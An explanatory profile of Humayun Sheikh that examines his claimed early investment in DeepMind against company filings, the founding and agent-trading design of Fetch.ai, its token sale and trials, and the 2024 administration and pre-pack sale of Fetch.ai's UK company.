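# Humayun Sheikh: from DeepMind investor to Fetch.ai and the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

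## Commodity trading, early companies and the DeepMind investment

Humayun Sheikh is a British entrepreneur who came to artificial intelligence (AI) from the commodities trade. He is best known as co-founder and chief executive of Fetch.ai, which builds software agents and a blockchain network for them, and as an early backer of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in January 2014. In 2024 he also became chairman of the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI Alliance), a group of blockchain projects with a common token. *Humayun Sheikh*, a speaker page for CoinDesk's 2025 conference, lists him as chief executive of Fetch.ai and chairman of the alliance.

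A software agent is a program that acts for a person or a firm, for example by searching, negotiating or paying. Fetch.ai's home page, *Search and Discover*, offers to book the next flight from Los Angeles to New York for two people, or to find a time and place for lunch with a friend. One agent can rarely finish such a job alone, since the airline and the restaurant run their own systems, so agents need a way to find and pay each other. Fetch.ai uses a blockchain for this, which is a shared transaction record kept by many computers, with no single owner. *Fetch.ai embeds itself in I-X community at intro event*, an Imperial College London news item by Jones and Silverman, describes agents that communicate and automate tasks over such a network. Fetch.ai's token, a tradable digital unit recorded on a blockchain, is called FET.

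Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Although Sheikh chairs the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, he has been cautious about how near either is. In a 2023 CNBC interview that Newsio republished, he compared AGI to reaching the moon and said of ChatGPT and similar systems, "We took a big jump, but we're not at the moon yet."

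### Mettalis, itzMe, uVue and Mettalex

According to IQ.wiki, an online encyclopedia of the cryptocurrency industry, Sheikh studied for a bachelor's degree in electrical, electronics and communications engineering at NED University in Karachi from 1991 to 1995. In 2003–04 he attended a course in business administration and management at the Cambridge Judge Entrepreneurship Centre. He worked in commodities for about 20 years, though it is unclear how much of that came before the course. His earliest directorship in the filings of the Mettalis companies, the commodities group he led, dates only from November 2013.

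IQ.wiki lists Sheikh as chairman of Mettalis from 2013 to 2017. Companies House, the UK company register, lists him as a director of Mettalis Recycling from 28 November 2013, which fits the first date, but it also shows him on the board of Mettalis Holdings until 26 May 2021. It lists him as controlling at least 75% of the votes in a third company, Mettalis Limited, from 6 April 2016. The UK began requiring companies to register their controllers that day, so his control may well be older. He most likely stopped running the group day to day in 2017. His colleague Jason Coleman joined the Holdings board that July, a month before Fetch.ai was founded.

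Sheikh wrote about the troubles of Mettalis in an article that Treasury Management International's *Humayun Sheikh* lists under his name as chief executive. According to the summary, Mettalis was among manufacturers that had "recently faced many problems", but financial technology helped it to flourish anyway. Two of the four directors of Mettalis Recycling then resigned on 30 April 2016, leaving Sheikh and Coleman. The lists of officers and controllers do not show whether the business closed, shrank or passed to someone else.

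Sheikh's move into machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, is usually said to have begun with itzMe. According to IQ.wiki, he founded itzMe in August 2014 and ran it until December 2017, and another company, Mettalex, was founded in June 2020. But Companies House records show that Mettalex Limited's first director took office on 7 August 2014, the same month itzMe was reportedly founded. The two names may belong to one company, with the 2020 exchange business moving into an existing shell. However, the officer list gives no former names, and it shows that Sheikh joined the board only on 22 July 2016, nearly two years after itzMe's reported founding. A founder need not be a director, but the gap weakens the match.

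In 2020 Sheikh launched Mettalex, which combined his work in commodities and technology. It was a decentralized exchange for commodity derivatives, which are contracts whose value follows the price of a good such as a metal. Traders dealt through code on a blockchain instead of through a firm in the middle. Crowdfund Insider's interview *Humayun Sheikh* covers his reasons for launching it and the UK financial regulator's ban on crypto derivatives. CoinDesk reported his claim that Mettalex was the first decentralized exchange for commodities. He ran it until June 2022, according to IQ.wiki, and remained a director afterward.

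uVue came in between and has lasted. Zonebourse's *Humayun Munir Sheikh*, a profile on a financial data site, describes a company that uses drones to provide surveillance services to farming. Endole's *Uvue Ltd*, a summary of its filings, dates the company to 5 August 2015 and names Sheikh as a director and its controller, with 13 shareholders in all. Its finances look strained. At the end of August 2024 it had assets of £1.17 million against liabilities of £7.53 million, and its staff had fallen from 38 to 21 within a year. The shortfall of £6.36 million was about £1.1 million smaller than a year earlier. Two lenders' charges, which are claims on a company's assets as security for a debt, went onto its record during 2024. A company in that position can carry on for as long as its creditors are willing to wait, and uVue was still active in late 2025.

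BeInCrypto's *Humayun Sheikh* says he "led teams" at uVue, itzMe and Mettalis, and calls his career in AI and machine learning "extensive". Based on these dates, that career before Fetch.ai consisted of about three years running small companies, plus any work he did at DeepMind.

### What Sheikh says about DeepMind

In an interview from around 2021, Sheikh said he had been introduced to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, about 15 years earlier. He said he worked with Hassabis for three to four years and helped commercialize the technology.

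That puts the introduction at about 2006, before DeepMind existed. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* gives its date of incorporation as 23 September 2010, under the placeholder name Friars 2022 Limited. Hassabis became a director that winter, according to a filing that Companies House received on 8 December. The "three to four years" could therefore start from either the introduction or the incorporation. If they start from the introduction, they end at about the time the company began, and Sheikh would have been an associate of Hassabis before there were any shares to own. Starting from the incorporation, they run almost exactly to the sale to Google, so he would have been involved for the whole time DeepMind was independent. The second reading suits the word "investor" better, though it doesn't account for the several years the two men had already known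 each other.

Others mainly describe Sheikh as an "early investor" or a "founding investor" in DeepMind. "Early investor" appears in UKTN's news report *Cambridge-based Fetch.ai by DeepMind pioneers scores £3.6M for developing decentralised AI* (March 2021) and on two conference pages, both titled *Humayun Sheikh*, from The AI Summit (2022) and London Tech Week (2024). IQ.wiki, CoinDesk (2025) and FXStreet's press release *Fetch.ai CEO Humayun Sheikh challenges crypto hype* (August 2025) use "founding investor". The press release also implies that he helped to build the laboratory. The CNBC piece uses both labels within its first two sentences. Neither has a legal definition, though "founding" suggests money at or near the company's formation, while "early" could cover anyone who invested before the large funds.

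The two "early investor" conference pages, CoinDesk's page and IQ.wiki all describe Sheikh in nearly the same words, as having supported the commercialization of early-stage AI and deep neural network technology. Conferences usually print the biography that a speaker sends them, so the four pages probably share one source, either Sheikh or his company.

Sheikh is also described as a "lead investor", which is a stronger claim. A lead investor negotiates the terms of a funding round and usually puts in the largest sum. DeepMind's ownership at the time of the sale makes it unlikely that Sheikh had that role, at least in the larger rounds.

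### What the company records show

The best evidence on that ownership comes from an annual return, a filing in which a UK company reports its share capital and shareholders. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, a republished Business Insider article, gives the holdings of six shareholders when Google bought the company. The percentages below are based on those holdings, and the values assume the reported price of about $600 million.

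| Shareholder | Shares | Share of total | Value at $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund (Peter Thiel's venture firm) | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $164 million |
| Demis Hassabis, co-founder | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $126 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder | 867,672 | 5.3% | $32 million |
| Shane Legg, co-founder | 736,406 | 4.5% | $27 million |
| Elon Musk, through a trust | 505,051 | 3.1% | $18 million |
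| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 13,126 | 0.1% | $0.5 million |
| All others | 6,358,011 | 38.8% | $233 million |
| Total | 16,406,358 | 100% | $600 million |

Sheikh is not among the six, but he may still have held shares, because the article selected notable people rather than the largest holders and included Hinton despite his tiny stake. If Sheikh still owned shares in January 2014, they are part of the nearly 39% in the last row before the total. Each 1% was worth about $6 million at the reported price, but nobody has published the figures needed to calculate his proceeds. He may also have held his shares through a company, or sold them before the Google acquisition. The price is uncertain too. LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people, lists it as more than $400 million, and at $400 million every value in the table would fall by a third. LittleSis names Thiel, Musk, Jaan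 Tallinn, Scott Banister and Horizons Ventures as owners, but not Sheikh. This is only weak evidence that he held no shares, because its list is also incomplete and omits Hinton.

DeepMind added Legg, Suleyman and the Estonian technology investor Tallinn to its board in appointments filed at Companies House on 27 January 2012. Luke Nosek of Founders Fund was also on the board, according to the DeepMind spokesperson quoted by Pulse. Neither source names Sheikh as a director. He could have advised Hassabis informally, as many small investors do, but there is no sign that he had a formal say in running the company.

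The date of his investment is also uncertain. DeepMind issued new shares on 28 December 2011 and 24 February 2012, and Companies House lists a further issue on 2 December 2013, less than two months before the sale. The forms for share issues give the number and price of the shares but not the buyers. However, DeepMind filed an annual return with a full list of shareholders as of 23 September 2011, exactly a year after its incorporation. If Sheikh is on that list, it would strongly support calling him a "founding investor". If he first appears in a later return, "early investor" would be more accurate, unless a nominee had previously held the shares for him.

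Two of Hassabis's remarks are consistent with DeepMind having had an early backer like Sheikh, though he doesn't mention Sheikh in either. Pulse reports that he called Thiel DeepMind's first "major" investor, which suggests that smaller sums came first. He has also said that "finding initial funding for this was very hard", as quoted in *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026) on Tremendous, an angel investor's blog. Even a small check in 2010 would therefore have mattered.

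It is quite believable that Sheikh invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. Journalists have repeated the claim for years, and it is consistent with the company's filings. But the only source for it is Sheikh himself, and the size of the stake, its date and what he made from it are unknown.

Sheikh's most puzzling claim is that he helped commercialize DeepMind's technology, because the company had so little to sell. Tremendous lists the lack of a product first among the good reasons not to invest. He might have looked for industrial uses or customers, which would have been a sensible job for a commodities trader, but no product, contract or customer from that period is linked to him.

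### Google's rescue and the lesson he drew

Sheikh has said that DeepMind would probably have failed if Google had not bought it. This is plausible, because a laboratory without sales depends on investors continuing to fund it, and research on this scale is expensive. In 2015, its first full calendar year under Google, DeepMind lost £54.3 million, of which £44.3 million went on payroll and related costs, according to Pulse.

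But those losses partly reflect growth that Google made possible. The staff grew from fewer than 100 people to more than 500 after the purchase, and an independent DeepMind would have hired more slowly and spent less. DeepMind also had wealthy backers and another possible buyer in Facebook, which had been interested before the sale and, like Google, wanted the laboratory to move to Silicon Valley. Sheikh is probably right that DeepMind needed a rich owner sooner or later, but it is less clear that the owner had to be Google.

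The experience taught Sheikh a lesson about who gets to profit from such research. In an interview quoted by IQ.wiki, he called machine learning models "the gold" and spoke of "commercializing them so that everybody can have a participation in it". He said Fetch.ai more or less started from that wish.

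## Founding Fetch.ai and building a market for software agents

Sheikh founded Fetch.ai in Cambridge in 2017 with Toby Simpson and Thomas Hain. Simpson, who became chief technology officer, knew the most about building agents. According to IQ.wiki, he produced the *Creatures* computer games in the 1990s and became head of software design at DeepMind in 2011, where he worked on learning systems inspired by biology. Hain, a machine learning professor at the University of Sheffield, became chief scientific officer. Sheikh brought business experience and money. He told VentureBeat in late 2025 that he had paid for the early work with his proceeds from the sale of DeepMind.

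Accounts differ on when that work began. VentureBeat puts it in 2015, while the company's launch announcement, which Unlock Blockchain published in 2018, gives 2016 as the founding year. The UK company dates only from 13 February 2018. *Meet our latest venture*, an announcement by early backer Outlier Ventures, describes a team that wanted to run systems of autonomous drones and turned to blockchains for this at the beginning of 2017. Sheikh's drone company, uVue, dates from August 2015, so Fetch.ai may well have grown out of a drone project and gradually become a separate business, which could explain the different dates.

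By 2018 the aim was much broader. In *AI, machine learning, blockchain*, Whitby's interview for a travel-industry conference, Sheikh said that only companies with "massive data stores" and a lot to spend could use AI effectively. He also objected to what middlemen charge, saying that a site like Airbnb costs the consumer about 10%, while a decentralized system would cost 0.1%.

The comparison is too favorable to the blockchain, because the $20 also pays for customer service and someone to complain to when the room is not as described. Sheikh accepted part of this point. He told Whitby that decentralization needed "an independent trust mechanism", and hoped tamper-proof ratings would provide it.

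### How the agents were meant to trade

Fetch.ai called its programs autonomous economic agents (AEAs), meaning software agents that earn or save money for their owners with little or no intervention. An AEA can be simple. For example, in a 2018 plan drawn up with the hotel-ordering firm wi-Q Technologies, an agent would offer a late checkout to guests who had ordered a lot of alcohol the day before. Sheikh also imagined each hotel room as an agent that would report a broken television.

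*Simple-OEF*, a guide for Fetch.ai developers from December 2020, sets out how two agents would find each other and trade. Take a train whose agent has something to sell, such as its exact position:

1. The train's agent registers with a search service, giving a blockchain address and a name, and has 60 seconds to confirm. It then describes itself as a moving vehicle of the type "mobility.railway.train" and lists what it sells.
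2. A traveler's agent searches for railway agents within a certain distance, and can narrow the search to one direction.
3. The search returns the train's name and distance. By default it leaves out the exact position, since the train's agent may want to charge for that.
4. The two agents contact each other directly and negotiate a price.
5. The traveler's agent pays in tokens, and the blockchain records the payment.

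The register removes any agent that stays silent for about an hour, so that searches don't fill up with dead entries. Fetch.ai's current registry has a similar rule.

According to Unlock Blockchain's report on the launch of FET, Fetch.ai's token, agents would use it to pay each other very small sums for data and services. Card fees would make such payments uneconomic. Fetch.ai also planned to charge a little FET for each search, to reward whoever ran the search service. Demand for the token would therefore grow as agents did more business.

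Much of this was still unfinished at the end of 2020. The search service did not yet check digital signatures when agents signed on, and it was still to be decentralized. At the 2018 launch, Fetch.ai had promised far more, including millions of transactions per second and a "smart ledger" on which the computing work that secured the network would also perform machine learning. Outlier Ventures wrote that year that agents were already active on an early version. Sheikh was more cautious, telling Whitby that he expected the first AEAs to be fully deployable by the end of 2019.

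### The Munich car park and the hotels

The best-documented attempt to use Fetch.ai's agents was a parking trial that the company launched in November 2020 with Datarella, a Munich blockchain company, at an office development in the city center. Cities Today's *Munich mobility trial rewards users for not parking* describes a phone app, M-Zone, through which people with parking spaces and people looking for one would automatically agree on a price.

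Sheikh told Fast Company that drivers would pay more to park close to the building and less to park farther away. The garage could raise its prices as it filled up or send drivers elsewhere. Electronics360 reported that registered users who left their cars at home earned FET by the minute, at a rate that depended on how full the garage was. But Fast Company describes the reward as public transit passes, so the scheme may have changed or offered both.

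One FET was worth 4.6 cents at the time, so a driver who stayed away for an eight-hour day would have needed to earn a token about every 22 minutes to make even a dollar.

The trial was an easy test of the idea, since an ordinary app with variable prices could have handled most of the task for one building and a known group of drivers. Negotiating agents would be more useful if many garages with different owners competed for the same cars. The partners hoped to expand to other parts of Munich in 2021, but it is unclear whether they did, and they do not seem to have published any results on driving or parking.

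Forkast reported on a later product, MOBIX, an app that let people pay for scooters and bicycles from companies such as Lime, Tier and Bolt and rewarded them for greener travel. Sheikh called it "an evolution" of the work that had begun with parking in Munich. MOBIX kept the rewards, but paying a scooter company's listed price involves much less negotiation between agents than was planned for the car park.

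In March 2021 UKTN described a Fetch.ai agent system "integrated with over 700,000 hotels", along with a marketplace for the manufacturer Festo. A company of Fetch.ai's size could hardly have signed up that many hotels individually, so the number probably reflects a connection to an existing booking database. It also doesn't measure how many rooms people booked. More than four years later Fetch.ai was presenting hotel booking by agents as a new product, which suggests that the first system never became an important sales channel.

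Other developers of business agents had similar trouble. *Will bots take over the supply chain?* (Xu, Mak and Brintrup, 2021) reviewed 132 studies of agents in supply chains and found that industry had been slow to adopt them, even though researchers had proposed such systems since the early 2000s. The usual explanations were immature technology, poor compatibility with companies' existing software and a lack of trust in AI. Sheikh's answer to the compatibility problem was to put an agent between the old system and the new one so that companies could keep their existing software, though a hotel would still have to trust the agent with its prices.

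### Selling the token

Fetch.ai had sold FET to the public well before the Munich trial, on 25 February 2019, through Binance Launchpad, the token-sale service of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Nearly 20,000 people placed orders and 2,758 of them got tokens, according to St John's Innovation Centre's *Fetch.AI raises $6m in successful token sale on Binance Launchpad* (2019). They bought 69,179,855 FET in 22 seconds, though Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, put the time at "about 10 seconds".

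The Blockchain's *Who says ICOs are dead?* (2019) gives a price of 8.67 cents per token and a limit of $3,000 per buyer for Fetch.ai's token sale. The sale raised $6 million, an average of about $2,175 per buyer. The money went to Fetch.AI Foundation Pte. Ltd, a Singapore body separate from the UK company.

The tokens on offer were 6% of the total supply, according to The Block's *Fetch.AI ICO sells out in 'about 10 seconds'* (2019), so the price valued all FET at about $100 million. The first AEAs were still months from full deployment by Sheikh's timetable, so buyers were betting either that an agent economy would develop or that other people's enthusiasm for one would raise the token's price.

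By the time of the Munich trial, the price had fallen by 47%. Someone who had bought the full $3,000 of FET would have held tokens worth about $1,590. Swings like this are a problem for a currency meant to be used for parking, because a garage owner who promises drivers a fixed number of tokens can't know what the promise will cost.

The public sale was a minor part of the funding. St John's Innovation Centre also reported a private round of $15 million, on top of seed money from Outlier Ventures. GDA Group, a digital-asset firm in Toronto, invested $5 million in March 2021 to fund research and development. The private round, GDA's investment and the Binance sale total $26 million, less than half of the roughly $60 million that VentureBeat says Fetch.ai had raised by late 2025.

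### From AEAs to a "personal AI"

An AEA could negotiate only if someone had first spelled out what its owner wanted. Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025), in *Fetch.ai*, consider this requirement a main reason earlier generations of agents never caught on. In their example of a trip from London to Delhi, a human assistant knows that saving £10 is not worth a nine-hour stopover in Moscow, but nobody can write down every such preference in advance. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can infer many of these preferences from an ordinary request.

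Three of the paper's five authors work at Fetch.ai. The other two are at Oxford, including Michael Wooldridge, who has studied agents since the 1990s. The paper is the fullest account of the current design, but the company had an interest in its conclusions.

In that design, developers write agents with uAgents, a Python library. Each agent signs up to the Almanac, a registry on the blockchain, and proves with a digital signature that it controls its address. It pays a fee in FET, which makes flooding the registry with fakes expensive, and must regularly renew its entry. Agentverse, an online platform, runs agents for their developers, stores messages for offline agents and offers a searchable copy of the registry. ASI:One, Fetch.ai's language model, divides the user's request among agents.

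Wooldridge and colleagues illustrate how the parts work together with an imaginary delivery. A user in Cambridge asks ASI:One to get a fragile package to Liverpool Street in London by 5 p.m. ASI:One infers that the item needs proper packing, finds a local packing firm's agent and returns a quote of 7 FET. Once the user agrees, a logistics agent invites couriers to bid. Each courier's agent sends a signed bid with a price and an arrival time, and the logistics agent rejects any bid whose signature fails. Another agent scores the couriers' reliability from their reviews. ASI:One then offers the user delivery by 4:30 p.m. for 25 FET. If the user accepts, a program on the blockchain holds the money until the package arrives.

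A signature proves which courier made the bid, but not that the courier is careful. The blockchain can hold 25 FET safely, but it can't verify that the vase is intact, so the parties still have to trust someone to confirm the delivery. The reliability scores are supposed to help with this, but the paper's sample code has only a placeholder for them. The paper also reports no tests with real users or couriers.

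The design is less decentralized than what Sheikh planned in 2018. Wooldridge and colleagues criticize rival systems for relying on one central coordinator, but ASI:One, a closed model owned by Fetch.ai, plays much the same role here. Agentverse's search also runs on a central copy of the registry. Developers can bypass both by using the Almanac directly, but an ordinary user who wants a flight is unlikely to.

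Fetch.ai launched ASI:One, its current consumer product, in late 2025 and markets it as a "personal AI". VentureBeat reports that it remembers each user's favorite airlines, diet and budget, and passes jobs to agents that represent brands. A separate service, Fetch Business, lets a company claim a name such as @Hilton by adding a short piece of code to its website. Fetch.ai had reserved thousands of these names before the companies asked for them, so a brand's name in the system doesn't mean the brand has joined.

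The agents can now pay through Visa or in stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to an ordinary currency, and users can set spending limits. This is sensible, since most people would rather pay for a flight in dollars, but it weakens the original case for FET. FET began as the agents' money and is now one of several ways for them to pay, as well as the shared token of the ASI Alliance.

### Sheikh's "Google of agents"

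Sheikh justifies the new product by comparing today's agents to websites before search engines. "Ninety percent of AI agents never get used because there's no discovery layer," he told VentureBeat, and he described Fetch.ai as "building the Google of agents".

He gave no source for the 90% figure. Even if it is right, agents may go unused for other reasons, such as working poorly or doing what people can already do on a website. A search engine for agents also needs enough agents worth finding. When Google started, the web was already full of pages people wanted to read, an advantage Fetch.ai lacks.

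*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) gives the most detailed outside account of Agentverse. Dey and Viradecha examined the platform's 204 documented endpoints, the addresses where other programs send requests, such as to start an agent or look one up. Only 29 worked fully with a standard access key. Another 15 needed extra credentials or parameters, and many of the rest returned errors because Fetch.ai had documented them before putting them into service or had since retired them. The working endpoints usually responded in about a fifth of a second.

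Dey and Viradecha also list 62 missing capabilities. That count overstates Agentverse's current shortcomings, because they measured it against their own design for an ideal platform in 2030, and the list includes insurance and lending for agents. But some gaps matter now. Agentverse kept no history of earlier versions of an agent's code, it could run only one copy of each agent, however popular, and all the agents in one account shared passwords and keys. The last finding conflicts with Wooldridge and colleagues, who write that Agentverse isolates each agent and so reduces the risk of leaked keys. The audit is the better evidence here, since Dey and Viradecha tested the live system. They still call Agentverse the strongest decentralized foundation available, but class it as "a capable prototype" rather than a finished product.

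Search, which was central to Sheikh's case, was among Agentverse's weaker parts. Agentverse showed at most 10,000 results for any query, and four of the eight keywords that Dey and Viradecha tried hit that limit. Its ratings consisted of a single star score. A search for "weather" returned 1,140 agents, and a user would have had little information for choosing between them.

Estimates of the number of agents vary widely. Fetch.ai claimed more than two million at the 2025 launch and 2.7 million in 2026, and Hayes (2026), in *Beyond the Token Merger*, cites company figures of up to 3 million. HOL's *State of AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 15 agent registries, found only 36,338 on Agentverse in March 2026. Hayes attributes the lower number to Dey and Viradecha's audit and calls it a count of "protocol-active" agents. But Dey and Viradecha took the number from HOL's survey, which they cite under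 the name of its author, Michael Kantor, and they describe the agents only as registered.

The two figures probably count different things. Kantor's tool reads the Almanac directly, according to Dey and Viradecha, and entries there expire unless the agent renews them. Fetch.ai's total seems to cover everything in the Agentverse directory, which may include agents that stopped running long ago. If so, about 36,000 agents were running in March 2026, and the millions are closer to a count of every agent ever created. However, HOL does not say how it treats expired entries, and Hayes quotes no response from Fetch.ai about the gap.

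Neither number measures how much the agents are used, and agents are easy to make. Sheikh says making one takes a minute. At a developer event in California in July 2025, Fetch.ai's judging criteria included the number of agents each entrant had created.

Hayes offers one sign of real activity, the network's 34 million transactions in 2025, or about 93,000 a day. But renewing an entry in the Almanac is itself a transaction, and 36,000 agents each renewing two or three times a day would account for nearly all of them. The total therefore can't show how often agents buy anything from each other.

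Google is also a powerful competitor to Fetch.ai. It created A2A, a shared language that lets agents from different companies find each other and divide up work, and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open software. By April 2026, more than 150 organizations supported A2A, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google had built it into their cloud services. Agents on Agentverse need an adapter to use it. Dey and Viradecha see this as the main commercial danger for Fetch.ai, since companies whose agents can already find each other through A2A may see no need to register on Agentverse.

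## The insolvency of Fetch.ai's UK company

By the time ASI:One came out, the UK company that had begun the project no longer owned the business. Its directors put it into administration on 23 January 2024, and the administrators sold its assets the same day to a company associated with its founder. *Wonop ApS v Simon Jagger & Ors* (Briggs, 2026) gives the most reliable account. It is Briggs's judgment in a High Court case that an unpaid creditor, the Danish company Wonop, brought against the administrators two years later.

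Administration is a UK insolvency procedure for a company that cannot pay its debts or probably soon won't be able to. An administrator takes over from the directors and runs the company, as PwC (2023) explained to the staff of another insolvent firm. Under *Nature of administration* (2020), the opening part of the statutory rules, the administrator is an officer of the court even if the directors made the appointment. The rules give the administrator three aims, in order. The first is to rescue the company, and the second is to get the creditors as a whole a better result than closing it down would. The third, allowed only if neither of the others is practicable, is to sell assets to pay secured creditors, who hold a charge on the company's assets, and a few others with priority. Even then, the administrator must not harm the remaining creditors unnecessarily.

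In a pre-pack sale, the parties agree on the deal before the company enters administration and complete it as administration starts. The business usually carries on through a different legal entity, as Installation International's *Engage Works enters administration as operations move to new company* explains. The sale is quick, so customers and staff have little time to leave. But the debts stay with the old company, which has only the sale price to pay them with, and ordinary creditors often hear about the sale after it is over. They have more reason to worry when the buyer already ran the business.

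### Which Fetch.ai failed

Fetch.ai was never a single company, which helps to explain why Sheikh could say it was fine while its UK company was insolvent.

| Legal body | Role | Position after January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch.ai Limited (2018), renamed FAI Realisations 2024 Limited | UK company that held patents and trademarks | Insolvent |
| Fetch.ai Foundation | Body based in the Netherlands | Not in administration, according to Fetch.ai |
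| Singapore subsidiary | Owned by the 2018 UK company | Unclear |
| Assmbl.AI Limited | Bought the UK business | Active |
| Fetch.ai Limited (2024) | New UK company | Active |
| Fetch Compute, Inc. | US company | Active in litigation in 2025 |

ReSolve, the advisory firm where the administrators worked, mentions the Singapore subsidiary but does not name it. The subsidiary may be Fetch.AI Foundation Pte. Ltd, the Singapore body that received the money from the 2019 token sale. If so, the failed company owned one "foundation", which was separate from the Dutch one. Law360 lists Fetch Compute as a claimant in a New York lawsuit, *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al*.

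The two UK companies called Fetch.ai Limited are easy to confuse. Companies House's *People for FETCH.AI LIMITED* shows that Sheikh and Coleman became directors of the new one on 27 January 2024, four days after the old one failed. Companies House's *Filing history for FAI REALISATIONS 2024 LIMITED* shows that the old company kept its name until 7 February. Two UK companies can't share a name, so the new one presumably started under another. Coinlive's *Is Fetch.ai going bankrupt*, a crypto news report, calls it "Fetch.ai 2024". The new company was still active in 2026 but had no employees, according to CorpSignals' *Fetch.ai Limited*.

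### The unpaid tokens

Wonop sued the old company for breach of contract in May 2022, alleging that the company had failed to pay the FET it owed. A month later, *Ex-Developer Sues Digital Co. For $1M In Unpaid Tokens* (Barnard, 2022) reported that a Danish software firm was suing a cryptocurrency developer for more than $1 million in tokens. The firm's director had written software that helped the developer raise $15 million from investors. This is almost certainly the same case, since Fetch.ai's private funding round also raised $15 million.

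In October 2023 Fetch.ai took its own legal action against the Danish developer, according to *UK Litigation Roundup* (Burbidge, 2023), though the outcome is unclear. On 17 November the court ordered the company to pay Wonop $746,165.98 plus interest and costs. Briggs puts the costs at £333,439.68. At about $1.25 to the pound, the debt and costs came to roughly £930,000.

That is not much for a project whose token had a market value of more than half a billion dollars. But that was the value of all FET in circulation, not cash held by the UK company. The company was still "pre-revenue" in January 2024, according to the administrators, despite the earlier hotel and parking projects.

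The UK company's last accounts, for the year to August 2022, showed a loss of £16.7 million and a write-down of £231 million after crypto prices plunged, according to a Bitcoinist article that drew on an Evening Standard report. A write-down cuts the recorded value of an asset, so it seems odd at first that this one was so much larger than the loss.

The likely explanation is that the company had earlier marked up the value of its tokens. Suppose a company records 1,000 tokens at 5p each, or £50, and revalues them at 50p when the market rises. The tokens are now recorded at £500, and the company can hold the paper gain of £450 in a reserve without counting it as profit. If the price then falls to 7p, the company writes the tokens down by £430. This comes out of the reserve, and would add to the year's reported loss only if the tokens fell below the original £50. On this reading, most of the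 £231 million was never money that Fetch.ai had earned or spent, though it could have raised cash by selling tokens while the price was high.

Fetch.ai gave a different reason for the shrinking assets, saying that the Evening Standard had mistaken the planned distribution of FET for a depletion of assets. Both explanations can be true, since a falling price makes each token worth less and a distribution leaves fewer of them. ReSolve wrote that by January 2024 the tokens did not belong to the UK company or its Singapore subsidiary. The UK company, which owed a creditor for unpaid FET, therefore had no FET to sell.

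The company's last 17 months are hard for outsiders to trace. On 8 November 2023, nine days before the court order, it moved the end of its accounting year from August 2023 to February 2024, and it went into administration before that longer year ended. As a result, it published no accounts for the period in which it ran out of money, though companies often change their accounting dates for ordinary reasons.

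### Restructuring or failure

Fetch.ai said in *CEO Humayun Sheikh Reaffirms Fetch.ai's Stability in Light of Recent Misreports* (2024), published on 31 January, that it had already announced a move to Dubai, that the move had required a restructuring, and that the Evening Standard had wrongly implied that Fetch.ai had collapsed. It said the foundation and FET remained in operation. Sheikh called the relocation "procedural" and said it affected "only the U.K. administrative entity".

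The evidence supports some of this. The network kept running, and two months later Fetch.ai announced the ASI Alliance with two other projects. ReSolve said the administration had not affected trading in FET, although the price had fallen by 27% in a month by the time Bitcoinist covered the story. Fetch.ai had also announced the move before the court order, in *Fetch.ai's crypto operations move to Dubai* (2023) on 19 October, although Wonop had been suing for 17 months by then.

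However, that announcement covered only the crypto operations. Fetch.ai promised that the rest of its work would not change, and did not mention closing a company. A solvent company can move to Dubai without appointing insolvency practitioners. At least on paper, the UK business stayed in England. Its buyer, Assmbl.AI, is another English company, and Companies House's *Company Overview for ASSMBL.AI LIMITED* lists the same registered office that Fetch.ai Limited had used.

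According to Bitcoinist, Sheikh told the Evening Standard that the company "was running on borrowed money" and could not afford what the court had ordered it to pay. He denied that the sale was a way around the order and said the proceeds "will be distributed to all the creditors". He also complained about unclear crypto regulation in the UK, and Coinlive reports that Barclays had closed the company's account.

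In their proposals to creditors, which Briggs quotes, the administrators gave a similar explanation, blaming "critical financial constraints". The company's sole shareholder did not want to provide more money after the November order, and there was a serious risk that someone would petition to wind the company up. The court order was therefore the immediate cause of the insolvency. The move to Dubai may have made the UK company easier to give up, but it does not explain why the company couldn't pay.

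The administrators did not name the shareholder in the passage Briggs quotes. Fetch.ai's statement describes its founder as "the largest shareholder, and major creditor", which doesn't quite fit a company with only one shareholder. Perhaps a holding company owned all the shares and Sheikh held the largest stake in it. If so, he offered the UK company his "personal support" on the same day that the administrators told creditors its owner had declined to fund it further.

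The directors appointed the administrators without going to court, and the debt to Wonop came from a court order rather than an agreement by Fetch.ai to pay. Bitcoinist wrongly reported that a court had ordered the administration, and both Bitcoinist and Coinlive wrongly reported that Fetch.ai had settled Wonop's claim.

### Where the £1.27 million went

Assmbl.AI, a connected party, paid £1.27 million. ReSolve had looked for rescue capital or a buyer in what it called "a wide marketing campaign", and said Assmbl.AI had made the best offer. This is believable, because the UK company had no revenue and no FET, and its patents and trademarks were probably worth most to the people already running the network.

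Still, it is hard to judge the "best offer" without knowing the number of bidders or the size of the next bid, and ReSolve's announcement includes neither. The search was also hurried, lasting at most 67 days over Christmas if it began after the court order. Assmbl.AI dates from 24 October 2023, more than three weeks before the order. Sheikh may have been reorganizing the business anyway, as he said, or preparing to lose in court.

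Briggs writes that most of the price then went back to the founder as a secured creditor, under security taken shortly before the administrators were appointed. He does not name the founder, but Fetch.ai's description of its founder as a major creditor suggests he means Sheikh.

Less than half of the £1.27 million sale price, under £635,000, was left for the administrators' costs and all other creditors. By January 2026 the company had no funds. The judgment does not mention any payment to Wonop. Coinlive reports that Sheikh put in £2.5 million of his own money, but that is almost twice the sale price, so the figure may include earlier loans or may be wrong.

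None of this is improper in itself. Founders often lend to their companies, and a lender with valid security is entitled to be paid ahead of ordinary creditors. Without the security, Sheikh would have had to share the money with Wonop in proportion to what the company owed each of them. Whether the arrangement was proper therefore depends largely on when he took the security and whether he lent new money in return.

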